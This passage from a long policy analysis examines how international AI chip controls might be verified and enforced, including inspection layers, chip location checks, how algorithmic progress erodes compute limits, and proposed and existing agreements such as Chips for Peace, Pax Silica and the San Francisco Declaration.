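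This treatment would put heavy pressure on a country that imports its chips. A non-member that makes its own chips and memory would lose much less, and its chips are also the hardest for outsiders to count. The scheme therefore depends on China's consent in particular. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to bring in nearly every other country, but acknowledge that neither is concerned enough yet to agree to a halt.

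### How much does a refusal take away?

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, that it follows the rules, that declared clusters aren't doing other work, and that there are no hidden clusters. A cheating government will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so monitoring declared data centres well is of little use if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

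They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could cover all four tasks:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three still need research, and the chip features may also need new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports estimates of 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely measure their own computing, then another four years to get enough of them into use. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner, and they benefit from the large number of people involved in frontier AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254.

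Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others. Together they would detect it 88% of the time (1 − 0.7^6). If the government refuses to cooperate and only national intelligence is left, the chance falls to 30%. The true numbers are unknown, and a few whistleblowers might still get word out, but inspectors would lose most of their protection against one method failing.

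A refusal can itself be evidence. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a country which won't cooperate has something to hide. How much this tells them depends on how often honest countries refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30% chance that a country has a secret program, and that a country with one would refuse entry 90% of the time:

- If honest countries refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a secret program from 30% to 79%.
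- If honest countries refuse 60% of the time, because they resent the inspections or want to protect military secrets, it rises to only 39%.

Refusing inspections is much better evidence of a secret program when most countries accept the rules. If a supplier group imposes inspections that many governments consider illegitimate, a country with a secret program can refuse along with them and attract little suspicion.

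### Can inspectors make up for lost years?

A government that refuses inspectors this year might accept them later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and assesses how easily governments could reverse each one. Barnett also worked on Scher's draft agreement.

Barnett classifies refusal of international verification as reversible, since a government can change its mind. But losing track of existing chips is difficult to reverse, and refusal makes that problem worse. If a country lets inspectors in after ten years of making chips in secret, they will find a large stock with no outside records of how many there should be. They can count what the government shows them, but can't easily tell whether it has shown them everything.

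The prospect of inspections could also encourage governments to stockpile chips first. Barnett worries that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might build up unmonitored computing beforehand, and that some may already have AI chips in military data centres that they won't declare. Diplomatic or economic pressure, or threats of force, might sway a few uncooperative countries. But if these countries have enough chips between them, tracking everyone else's may no longer be sufficient.

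Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than old ones, because only a few factories make them. He therefore recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated and selling chipmaking equipment only to places that are likely to accept verification later. This is a good approach to countries that have no chip industry yet, but it comes late for China, whose factories already have hundreds of foreign lithography machines. Refusing to sell China more equipment may also give it more reason to keep its chip output secret.

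The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of these developments are, and Barnett says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early. A government less worried about AI could accept the same analysis and still think inspections aren't worth it.

### Could chips report where they are?

The main American proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require advanced AI chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorised place or tampered with it.

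A chip can show roughly where it is without a satellite receiver. A trusted server can send it a message, receive a reply with a digital signature that only that chip can produce, and measure how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres, because the signal had to go there and back. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

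The supplier would learn from the check which chip responded and roughly where it was, but not what it was computing or for whom. The check also works only if nobody can forge the signature. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand attacks by a determined state, since individual researchers with small budgets have broken those of several leading companies. Location checks would probably be more useful against ordinary smugglers than against governments.

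For this reason, Barnett wants stricter checks than the bill would require at first. New chips would have to prove their location to work, and owners couldn't turn the check off. This would make stolen chips much less useful, but like Belfield's remote enforcement, it might let a foreign supplier shut down chips a country bought legally.

China objected to this possibility before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence of either.

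The regulator's suspicion may have been sincere, convenient or both. An outsider can't easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function. American inspectors would have the same problem with a Chinese chip that reported its own location, because Chinese engineers would have designed the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the monitoring in separate, simpler devices that both sides have examined, and requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That might reassure both governments, but they would have to agree on the design and let each other inspect the devices.

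Location checks don't solve the problem of counting chips a country makes for itself. An American law can require Nvidia to add the checks to its exports, but it can't make Huawei add them to processors that never leave China. If buyers move from Nvidia to Huawei to avoid the checks, suppliers will know less about where the world's AI chips are.

### Would monitoring drive buyers away?

China's behaviour in 2025 suggests that a country might avoid buying chips that can be tracked. In the weeks after the regulator summoned Nvidia, Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. But they also wanted to help Huawei, and the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had recently said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. They might therefore have discouraged the purchases even if nobody in Congress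 had mentioned tracking.

The effect of monitoring on other countries probably depends on what other chips they can buy. Suppose a data-centre company values an Nvidia chip at 100 and the best unmonitored alternative at 60, after allowing for price. The company would switch only if monitoring lowered the Nvidia chip's value to it by more than 40, through inconvenience or fear of a shutdown. If the alternative improved to 90, a drop of just over 10 would be enough. Suppliers could therefore impose monitoring for years with little loss of sales, then lose many customers soon after a competitor caught up.

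Monitoring could also increase sales if the alternative is a ban. Baker and colleagues think suppliers could sell more chips if they could check how buyers used them. A company in Malaysia that needs an American licence might welcome a location check if it made the licence easier to get, but a company that could previously buy without conditions would probably see it as a burden.

Second-hand chips also make counting harder. If only new chips have location checks, older ones become more valuable to anyone who wants to avoid monitoring, and the checks would take several years to cover most of the market.

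### Is a full count necessary?

Outsiders may only need to detect a large secret program, not know how many chips a country has. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of big data centres, and a frontier training run needs many chips in use for a long time, as well as electricity, builders and skilled researchers. An intelligence agency therefore has several chances to notice such a program, even if its estimate of the country's chip production is wrong by a factor of two.

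This reply is strong if the rule forbids only the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s would need a little over a day to reach 10^24 operations. At the same speed, the chips would take almost four months to reach 10^26, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. To do such a run in secret, a government would therefore have to hide a fairly large cluster for months, or a larger one for less time.

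The case for relying on outside detection is weaker if smaller training runs are dangerous too. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that outsiders could find a cluster of that size. Developers are also learning to spread training over several sites, each of which would be harder to notice than a single large one.

Some rules require a count of chips, whatever the size of any training run. Scher's draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips member countries make each year, so that none could build up a large reserve and then leave. A search for secret data centres could reveal that a country had cheated, but it couldn't confirm that the country had stayed within its limit.

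Better algorithms will make the search harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or a little over one year at the fastest. Outsiders who can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 chips might by then need to find clusters of a few hundred.

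## How long would a regime without consent hold?

A government may withhold chips to keep its own AI ahead of a rival's, or to prevent anyone else from training a model above a level it considers dangerous. Algorithmic progress that everyone shares need not close the government's lead, but it makes a fixed limit steadily harder to enforce.

### Why can a lead outlast a limit?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Developers also get better performance from a given budget each year, which the paper calls the "performance effect", and this helps the biggest spenders too.

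Suppose the leading country can carry out a training run of 10^26 operations and its rival one of 10^24, and everyone's algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After about four years, the rival can do with 10^24 operations what used to take 10^26, while the leader can do what used to take 10^28. The rival is still behind by a factor of 100, but it has passed any limit set at the leader's starting point. The leader may also have increased its lead by buying more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

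However, a hundredfold lead in compute may bring little advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that extra compute brings diminishing returns, so models with small training budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that all three also worked on, shows that this depends on how one measures performance. The gap eventually closes on measures that have a ceiling, such as winning at chess against humans, where a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion and a stronger computer gains nothing more. The gap may last on measures without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete.

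Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so a model trained with a hundredfold lead would make about half as many errors as its rival. If the rival's model fails at 10% of the steps in a task, the leader's fails at 5%. Some years later the rates might be 1% and 0.5%. The gap would be only half a percentage point instead of five, but the leader's model could still complete tasks about twice as long at the same reliability. That may matter little to a government that wants AI for routine office work, but a great deal to one whose hackers compete directly with the other side's.

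Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, for capabilities with a ceiling, export controls delay a rival but don't hold it back permanently. They also find that the gap usually widens before it narrows, so a control can look like a lasting success in its early years.

### How quickly does a limit wear away?

A simple formula gives the time until a country can train a model that the limit was supposed to rule out:

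years to reach the limit = ln(limit / present compute) / ln(yearly efficiency gain × yearly hardware growth)

ln is the natural logarithm. The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms each year reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Hardware growth is the factor by which the country's own training compute rises each year. The limit is measured in operations at the algorithmic efficiency of the year the rule began, so it represents a fixed level of capability.

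Take a country with one hundredth of the limiting compute. The top of the fraction is ln(100), or about 4.6.

- With a threefold efficiency gain and no new hardware, it reaches the limit in 4.6 / ln(3), or about 4.2 years.
- If its hardware also grows 1.5-fold a year, it takes about 3.1 years.
- With a sixtyfold efficiency gain and no new hardware, it takes about 1.1 years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later.

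Stricter denial adds little time because the delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in compute. At the threefold annual rate, cutting the country's compute by another factor of ten would delay it by only 2.1 more years.

The formula treats algorithms as available to everyone, but AI companies keep many of their methods secret. That would slow a country that has to rediscover them. But a country can also learn from the leader's finished models through distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. In an early case described in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, distillation preserved 97% of a model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute.

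The formula also assumes that the country always devotes the same share of its chips to its largest training run. A government that normally used a tenth of its chips this way could stop other work and immediately make the run ten times larger. The formula also leaves out what a model gains from computing for longer when someone uses it.

Denying a country chips might also slow its research on algorithms, but probably not by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many of the past innovations it catalogues could still have been discovered under various caps on compute. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American-led export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

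### How fast are algorithms improving?

Several well-known estimates of the yearly gain are around three- or fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, an MIT group's estimate of threefold, and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

A newer and lower estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four earlier figures into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of how much the computing needed to run a model of a given skill has fallen, because he is mainly interested in how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. Another of the four figures is only about 1.1-fold because it leaves out improvements that work better at larger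 scale. Without that figure, the average would be close to threefold.

Other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a ninefold gain among the models with the best algorithms, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses about tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. His guess includes the gains from post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Most older estimates largely missed those gains. Ho thinks much of the overall gain comes from better training data, not better algorithms.

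The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post by Scher, who also led MIRI's draft agreement. Scher found the least training compute that had achieved each of several scores on a general index of AI ability, then measured how quickly those amounts fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average gives about sixtyfold a year, while the median is sixteenfold. Scher forecast a twentyfold fall over the next year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

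A commenter on the full post on the forum LessWrong objected that the method was unreliable because its results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests. Scher replied that he wasn't confident in any particular number either. The commenter's own forecast for one model still implied a thirteenfold fall in a year, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the likely result.

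Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce, with less compute, a capability that someone has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can distil the leader's models and know which goals are achievable. It is the more relevant rate for a country held below a fixed limit if someone else has already passed that limit and the country can learn from the result. If nobody has, the lower estimates are probably a better guide.

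There is also some evidence that countries with little compute gain less from new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. For a run of 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms might bring only a twentyfold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for large models.

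A twentyfold gain over ten years is about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a country would need about 15 years to make up a hundredfold gap. But a country that can run 10^24 operations is working at a scale where these innovations help a lot, so the result is less reassuring about China than about hobbyists. The result is also uncertain because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the researchers extrapolated from there.

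These are the times that different rates imply for a country starting at one hundredth of the limit:

| Yearly efficiency gain | No new hardware | Hardware growing 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

The evidence is too weak to settle on one row, but most central estimates are between threefold and tenfold. A supplier group should therefore expect a fixed limit to hold such a country back for two to four years, and somewhat less if the country can still add chips.

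### How else does control decay?

Chips already sold keep working after a supplier stops deliveries. Suppose the country in the example loses a tenth of its chips each year and can't replace any of them. If efficiency triples each year, it would still reach the limit in about 4.6 years, only five months later than if every chip had survived.

**Buyers can replace American parts and tools.** An analyst at the research firm TrendForce says in Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) that Chinese authorities now require new chip plants to use a minimum share of domestic equipment to get a construction permit. The rule would still apply to plants that prefer American tools if Washington lifted its controls, which makes the shift harder to reverse.

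Toolmakers in allied countries have a harder task. A single chip made with American equipment can bring a whole machine under the foreign direct product rule, so replacing most of the machine's American content is not enough to avoid the rule. A Dutch or Japanese company would need chips from a factory with no American machines. Such factories are most likely to appear in China, as its plants replace their foreign tools. Allied companies may therefore find it hard to escape American jurisdiction for some years, and easier later if China succeeds in replacing those tools.

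**Suppliers lose money they could spend on research.** ASML expects China to account for 20% of its sales in 2026. If it lost those sales and spent the same share of its revenue on research, its research budget would fall by a fifth unless other customers bought more. They might well do so now, while memory makers are building new plants, but the loss would matter more in a slump.

**Governments can trade controls away.** In July 2025, according to Electronics360, the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, and China eased some of its controls on materials such as gallium and germanium. Each such bargain may be sensible, but a regime that lasts ten years has to survive many of them.

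**A rival supplier, most obviously Huawei, can offer chips to countries that the regime excludes.** In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. That same month, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably broken those rules to get them made. A data-centre company that also wants Nvidia chips has good reason to heed that warning.

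Huawei's main obstacle is supply, since it can't yet meet demand in China. But Beijing could win influence with fairly small exports. The AI Diffusion Rule's three-year cap was about 50,000 H100s per country. If an Ascend chip had half the performance of an H100, China could match that cap with 100,000 Ascends, about 3% of the most it might make in a year. It could supply one or two countries on that scale despite its shortage, but not all the countries that might ask.

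Even a few such sales could weaken the suppliers' position elsewhere, because a government that can credibly threaten to buy from Huawei can ask Washington for better terms without buying any Chinese chips.

### When would more time be enough?

Defenders of the controls can reply that the most advanced models keep improving too. This is a good reply if they want a lead and relative advantage is what matters. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. They add that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so much that better models don't help the defence.

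To keep a lead, the suppliers must also add computing power about as fast as the rival does. That looks likely at least until China can make chips with its own EUV machines, which probably won't happen before 2030. The reply is therefore fairly strong for the rest of this decade. It doesn't help with a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability, because a better model abroad doesn't make a rival's dangerous model any safer.

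Limiting compute for safety can also conflict with preserving the suppliers' lead. If the suppliers obey the limit they impose on others, their own training runs stop growing. A rival that starts a hundredfold behind and expands its hardware 1.5-fold a year would then catch up in about 11 years, even without better algorithms. If the suppliers exempt themselves, they can keep their lead, but other countries will have less reason to see the limit as a safety rule.

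Another reply is that governments can lower the limit as algorithms improve, and could also set it low from the start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposed international agreements and finds thresholds for outright bans on training runs ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Algorithmic progress would take 6.3 years to offset that thousandfold difference if efficiency triples each year, or 3 years if it increases tenfold each year. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. Inspectors would also monitor smaller runs to see how much algorithms had improved, and could then adjust the limit.

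But a lower limit brings smaller clusters under the rules. The 16 H100s that Scher's draft lets owners keep unregistered would need about two years to do 10^24 operations. After three years of threefold annual gains, they could train an equally capable model in about four weeks. Inspectors would then have to look for machines that a small company or a university department might own.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which a few manufacturers could build controls into the world's chips is ending. It estimates that secure metering is five and a half to eight years from wide use, longer than any of the times in the table above. Chips with secure metering would therefore probably come too late to enforce a falling limit on a country that starts at one hundredth of that limit.

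Lowering the limit works best if algorithms improve slowly, at threefold a year or less, and governments can agree on changes quickly. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a three-year delay in lowering the limit would leave it a thousand times too high. Governments could slow this improvement by restricting research on algorithms, which Barnett thinks they would need to do for any restraint lasting more than a few months. But controlling ASML or TSMC doesn't give a government authority over researchers in other countries, so the regime would need those countries' consent to restrict their research.

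The last reply is that a few years may be enough. Governments might need the delay only until they have built defences, learned to make advanced AI safe or negotiated an agreement. The dangerous period could be short if AI begins to speed up its own development. Tadepalli models this as a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. This happened in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli says the data are too uncertain to treat that figure as a probability.

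If such an acceleration happened, a leader two years ahead might build strong defences before anyone else reached the limit. But algorithms would also improve faster than the table assumes. If the new methods leaked, the limit would fail sooner, so the leader would have to keep them secret as well as withhold chips.

The timing of the delay matters as much as its length. A two-year dangerous period that began on the day the limit took effect would fit within the 4.2 years available at a threefold gain, but it would only just fit at tenfold and would not fit at sixtyfold. If the danger began three years later, even a threefold gain would leave only 1.2 years of protection. Suppliers who impose a limit early therefore risk using up most of the delay before they need it, but waiting gives other countries more time to buy chips.

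## What would winning consent cost, and what would it add?

If denial works for only a few years, suppliers may want rules that other countries will keep following afterwards. Suppliers would probably have to give something in return, and the right offer depends on what they want a country to do.

### What could suppliers offer?

**Assured chip access** would appeal to almost any host country. At 2025 prices, 50,000 H100s, the three-year cap for a middle-tier country under the AI Diffusion Rule, would cost about $1.6 billion. The buyer would pay for the chips, so the supplier's main concession would be giving that buyer priority over other customers. While memory is scarce, promising chips to India leaves fewer for American companies. Some American lawmakers want the opposite. The GAIN Act, a bill discussed in the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission’s public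 consultation for the Chips Act*, would give American companies first call on American chips. A guarantee would also weaken the suppliers' threat to stop sales. But it would help persuade countries not to build substitutes, at least if they fear being cut off.

**Shared computing centres**, owned by several governments, could make verification easier and diversion harder. Inspectors would have one site to check instead of a dozen, and smugglers would have fewer places to get chips from. But these centres are expensive. In November 2026 the United States, India, Japan and Australia promised more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI infrastructure in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*. At 2025 prices, the whole sum would buy about 2,700 H100s, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. CNAS (2025), a Washington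 think tank, suggested instead giving countries useful AI applications so that they want less frontier computing of their own. That might satisfy a government that wants better hospitals, but not one that fears dependence, because a supplier can withdraw an application more easily than a chip.

**A vote on the rules** would not require suppliers to give up any chips, but other countries could outvote them. It would probably help most with diversion, because preventing diversion takes years of routine work by host governments, and officials have more reason to look hard for evasion of a rule they helped write. Suppliers could offer something weaker, such as notice and a hearing before each new restriction, but buyers could stock up during the notice period, as Chinese chipmakers did with ASML's machines in 2023.

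**Security guarantees** can help supplier countries refuse sales to China, since refusing risks Chinese retaliation. Allies could promise to share scarce materials or compensate the companies that China targets. A military guarantee might also dissuade a country from building substitutes. South Korea gave up a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1970s under American pressure, and kept American protection. But a promise to fight is a very large commitment to make in exchange for cooperation on chips, and the United States can't easily win South Korea's cooperation by offering a guarantee that South Korea already has.

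**Equal inspection** means that supplier countries would open their own data centres to the inspectors they send to others. This would help with verification, where threats are least effective. The United States made a similar offer on nuclear power after West Germany and Japan had worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. As a nuclear-weapon state, it had no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept inspections, but it offered to open its civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, excluding sites important to national security. For AI, the burden would fall mainly on five American companies, which own most of the computing power that analysts can trace. They would risk exposing trade secrets, and the US government would have to let foreigners check whether it was keeping its own rules.

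### How does Chips for Peace combine benefits with denial?

The best-known plan for offering benefits and threatening denial together comes from O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. The name refers to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to international rules for both spreading nuclear technology and containing it. Members would make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would make sure that frontier AI in its territory meets common standards against catastrophic risks. Governments would monitor large computing providers to find the developers concerned.
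- **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gain most from AI would pay for programs that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South.
- **Nonproliferation.** Members would coordinate export controls on chips, and perhaps on cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models, so that outsiders could not undercut the rules.

The benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, while denial stops a country from doing better by staying out. Belfield's conditional access also relies on denial, but O'Keefe emphasises benefits much more. Recipients could choose from cash, training, subsidised use of AI models, help adapting the models to local needs, and computing capacity to run them. O'Keefe wants recipient countries "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and well represented in designing the whole agreement.

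The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because together they can exclude others from the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the package. O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit countries that aren't democracies, but says the agreement would be much weaker without China if China builds its own chip industry.

A central organisation would publish standards, and national regulators would apply them. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their own intelligence services and police. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier AI hardware and software.

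The plan has several gaps, most of which O'Keefe acknowledges. Nobody yet knows what the safety standards should contain or whether inspectors could enforce them at an acceptable cost. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and arms-control bodies are often short of money. Governments may also be lenient toward AI they build themselves. Some countries in the Global South think the IAEA's benefit-sharing has fallen short of its promises, so they may want to see the benefits before accepting the restrictions.

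### What do the current agreements require?

The United States has organised two international declarations and an export program since late 2025. They involve much smaller commitments from other countries than Chips for Peace would.

**Pax Silica** is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. The Korea Herald's *US, S. Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration* reports that seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel. By the end of a June 2026 summit, the declaration had 24 signatories, including the European Union, the Netherlands, India and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan takes part but has not signed, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026).

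NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes the full declaration. Members "encourage", "support" and "intend" cooperation in areas including investment security and the protection of sensitive technology. On access, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, described this to reporters in stronger terms, as "reliable access", according to The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*. The declaration sets no quantity of chips and includes no inspections or penalties.

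Members get some practical help, including State Department "concierge" services for those that want to buy American AI products. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) also describes help with shipping through Panama, a training school run with Stanford University, and $50 million for an application to speed up the movement of critical goods.

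At the June summit, 35 signatories endorsed a separate statement on AI, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Chips for Peace would use access to win agreement on safety rules, whereas Washington was using its new coalition to discourage strict ones.

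**The American AI Exports Program**, now called the American SI Exports Program, promotes packages of American technology to foreign buyers. Each package must include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms, from 78 applications. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, diplomats will offer a "menu" of the groups' packages, and the groups get faster export-licence reviews and help with federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with a smaller package for a single deal.

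The leading company in each group must have its headquarters in the United States, and no Chinese company may take part. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), the owner of the AI model must be at least 51% American. A group is presumed to have enough American content if 51% of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States, a threshold that is hard to meet with processors made in Taiwan and mostly Korean memory.

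Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that foreign companies can join a group, but not lead one, if they have no ties to a country of concern, currently China. The Atlantic Council had thought they could not participate at all. The American commerce secretary selects the packages based on the US national interest, and buyers can choose from those packages or decline. Buyers still depend on American export licences, which also remain the means of enforcement.

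The United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration, a supply-chain pact, on 15 November 2026. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

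Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement and the signed text. The signatories agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and declare that protecting them is a shared task. They also plan five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and supply-chain security. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology. This could help prevent diversion if customs services start sharing information. But the department's summary mentions no penalties, and a government could join every working group without letting anyone count its chips.

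### Do members get a say?

Singapore's experience suggests that members of Pax Silica have little say over American rules. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the date on the Commerce Department's press release about new chip licences for five countries, including Singapore. Membership did not protect it from the restriction, which also applied to four non-members (Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil). Vietnam, another non-member, did not face it.

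The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that Pax Silica offered partners access with no licensing requirements attached "yet". The November rule is not part of Pax Silica, but a company in Singapore that needs a licence is unlikely to care which department requires it. Similarly, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June but was still trying to stop the MATCH Act at the end of November.

Members may gain more influence later. The San Francisco signatories want to draw up a joint list of critical technologies, and governments that help write it can argue about what it includes. The working groups also give officials regular opportunities to object. But the United States does not have to wait for their agreement before changing its own controls.

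Some Europeans think joining Pax Silica makes the EU dependent. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* calls the arrangement a form of advanced vassalage and contrasts it with European speeches about digital sovereignty. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says membership contributes to that sovereignty, and also mentions the EU's new plan for its chip industry. According to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, Helberg offers Pax Silica as an alternative to "digital sovereignty", which he thinks can lead countries to duplicate one another's investments.

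Helberg and the Commission therefore seem to disagree about whether members should build substitutes for American technology. They could both support the declaration because it doesn't settle the question. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* quotes an Israeli official who spoke of "Collaborative Sovereignty", a phrase vague enough for either side to accept. The agreement between Helberg and the Commission is real, but it may not last if Washington asks Europe to drop a particular project.

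### Could Europe bargain by making itself indispensable?

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, thinks Europe should rely on what other countries need from it. The EU wants to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but the Commission forecasts 11.7%. ASML estimates that reaching the target would cost more than €250 billion, and Europe would still depend on others for much of the supply chain.

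The think tank would replace the target with a policy of "strategic indispensability". Europe would protect the chokepoints it already has, such as ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, and invest early in technologies that could become new ones. Its candidates include advanced packaging, where the Dutch company Besi is strong, and chips that exchange data using light. The Commission would identify which foreign chipmakers depend on European parts, coordinate export decisions across the EU, and prepare retaliatory options in case another country cut off Europe's chip supply.

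Dylan found that the Dutch got little leverage from ASML because they were too exposed to losses and American escalation. A joint European decision would give the United States more to lose by escalating, and a proposed solidarity fund would compensate companies hurt by export controls.

The threat may still not be credible. Withholding EUV machines would damage ASML and might stop the production of chips that Europe itself wants. National governments would also have to stay united while their own companies suffered, and the EU was already willing to trade away a sanction to rescue one small supplier from China. Europe would probably gain more by using the policy to ask for advance consultation, a small concession for Washington, than by threatening to shut down the supply chain.

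The strategy is mainly meant to protect Europe's own access to chips. If it worked, the United States would need European agreement more often, but Indonesia would still have no say. A larger group of suppliers might even find it easier to impose rules on everyone else.

### What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but no reported agreement between the two governments covers chips, limits on computing or inspection. Trump ruled out slowing down. He also did not want to "open it up" to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

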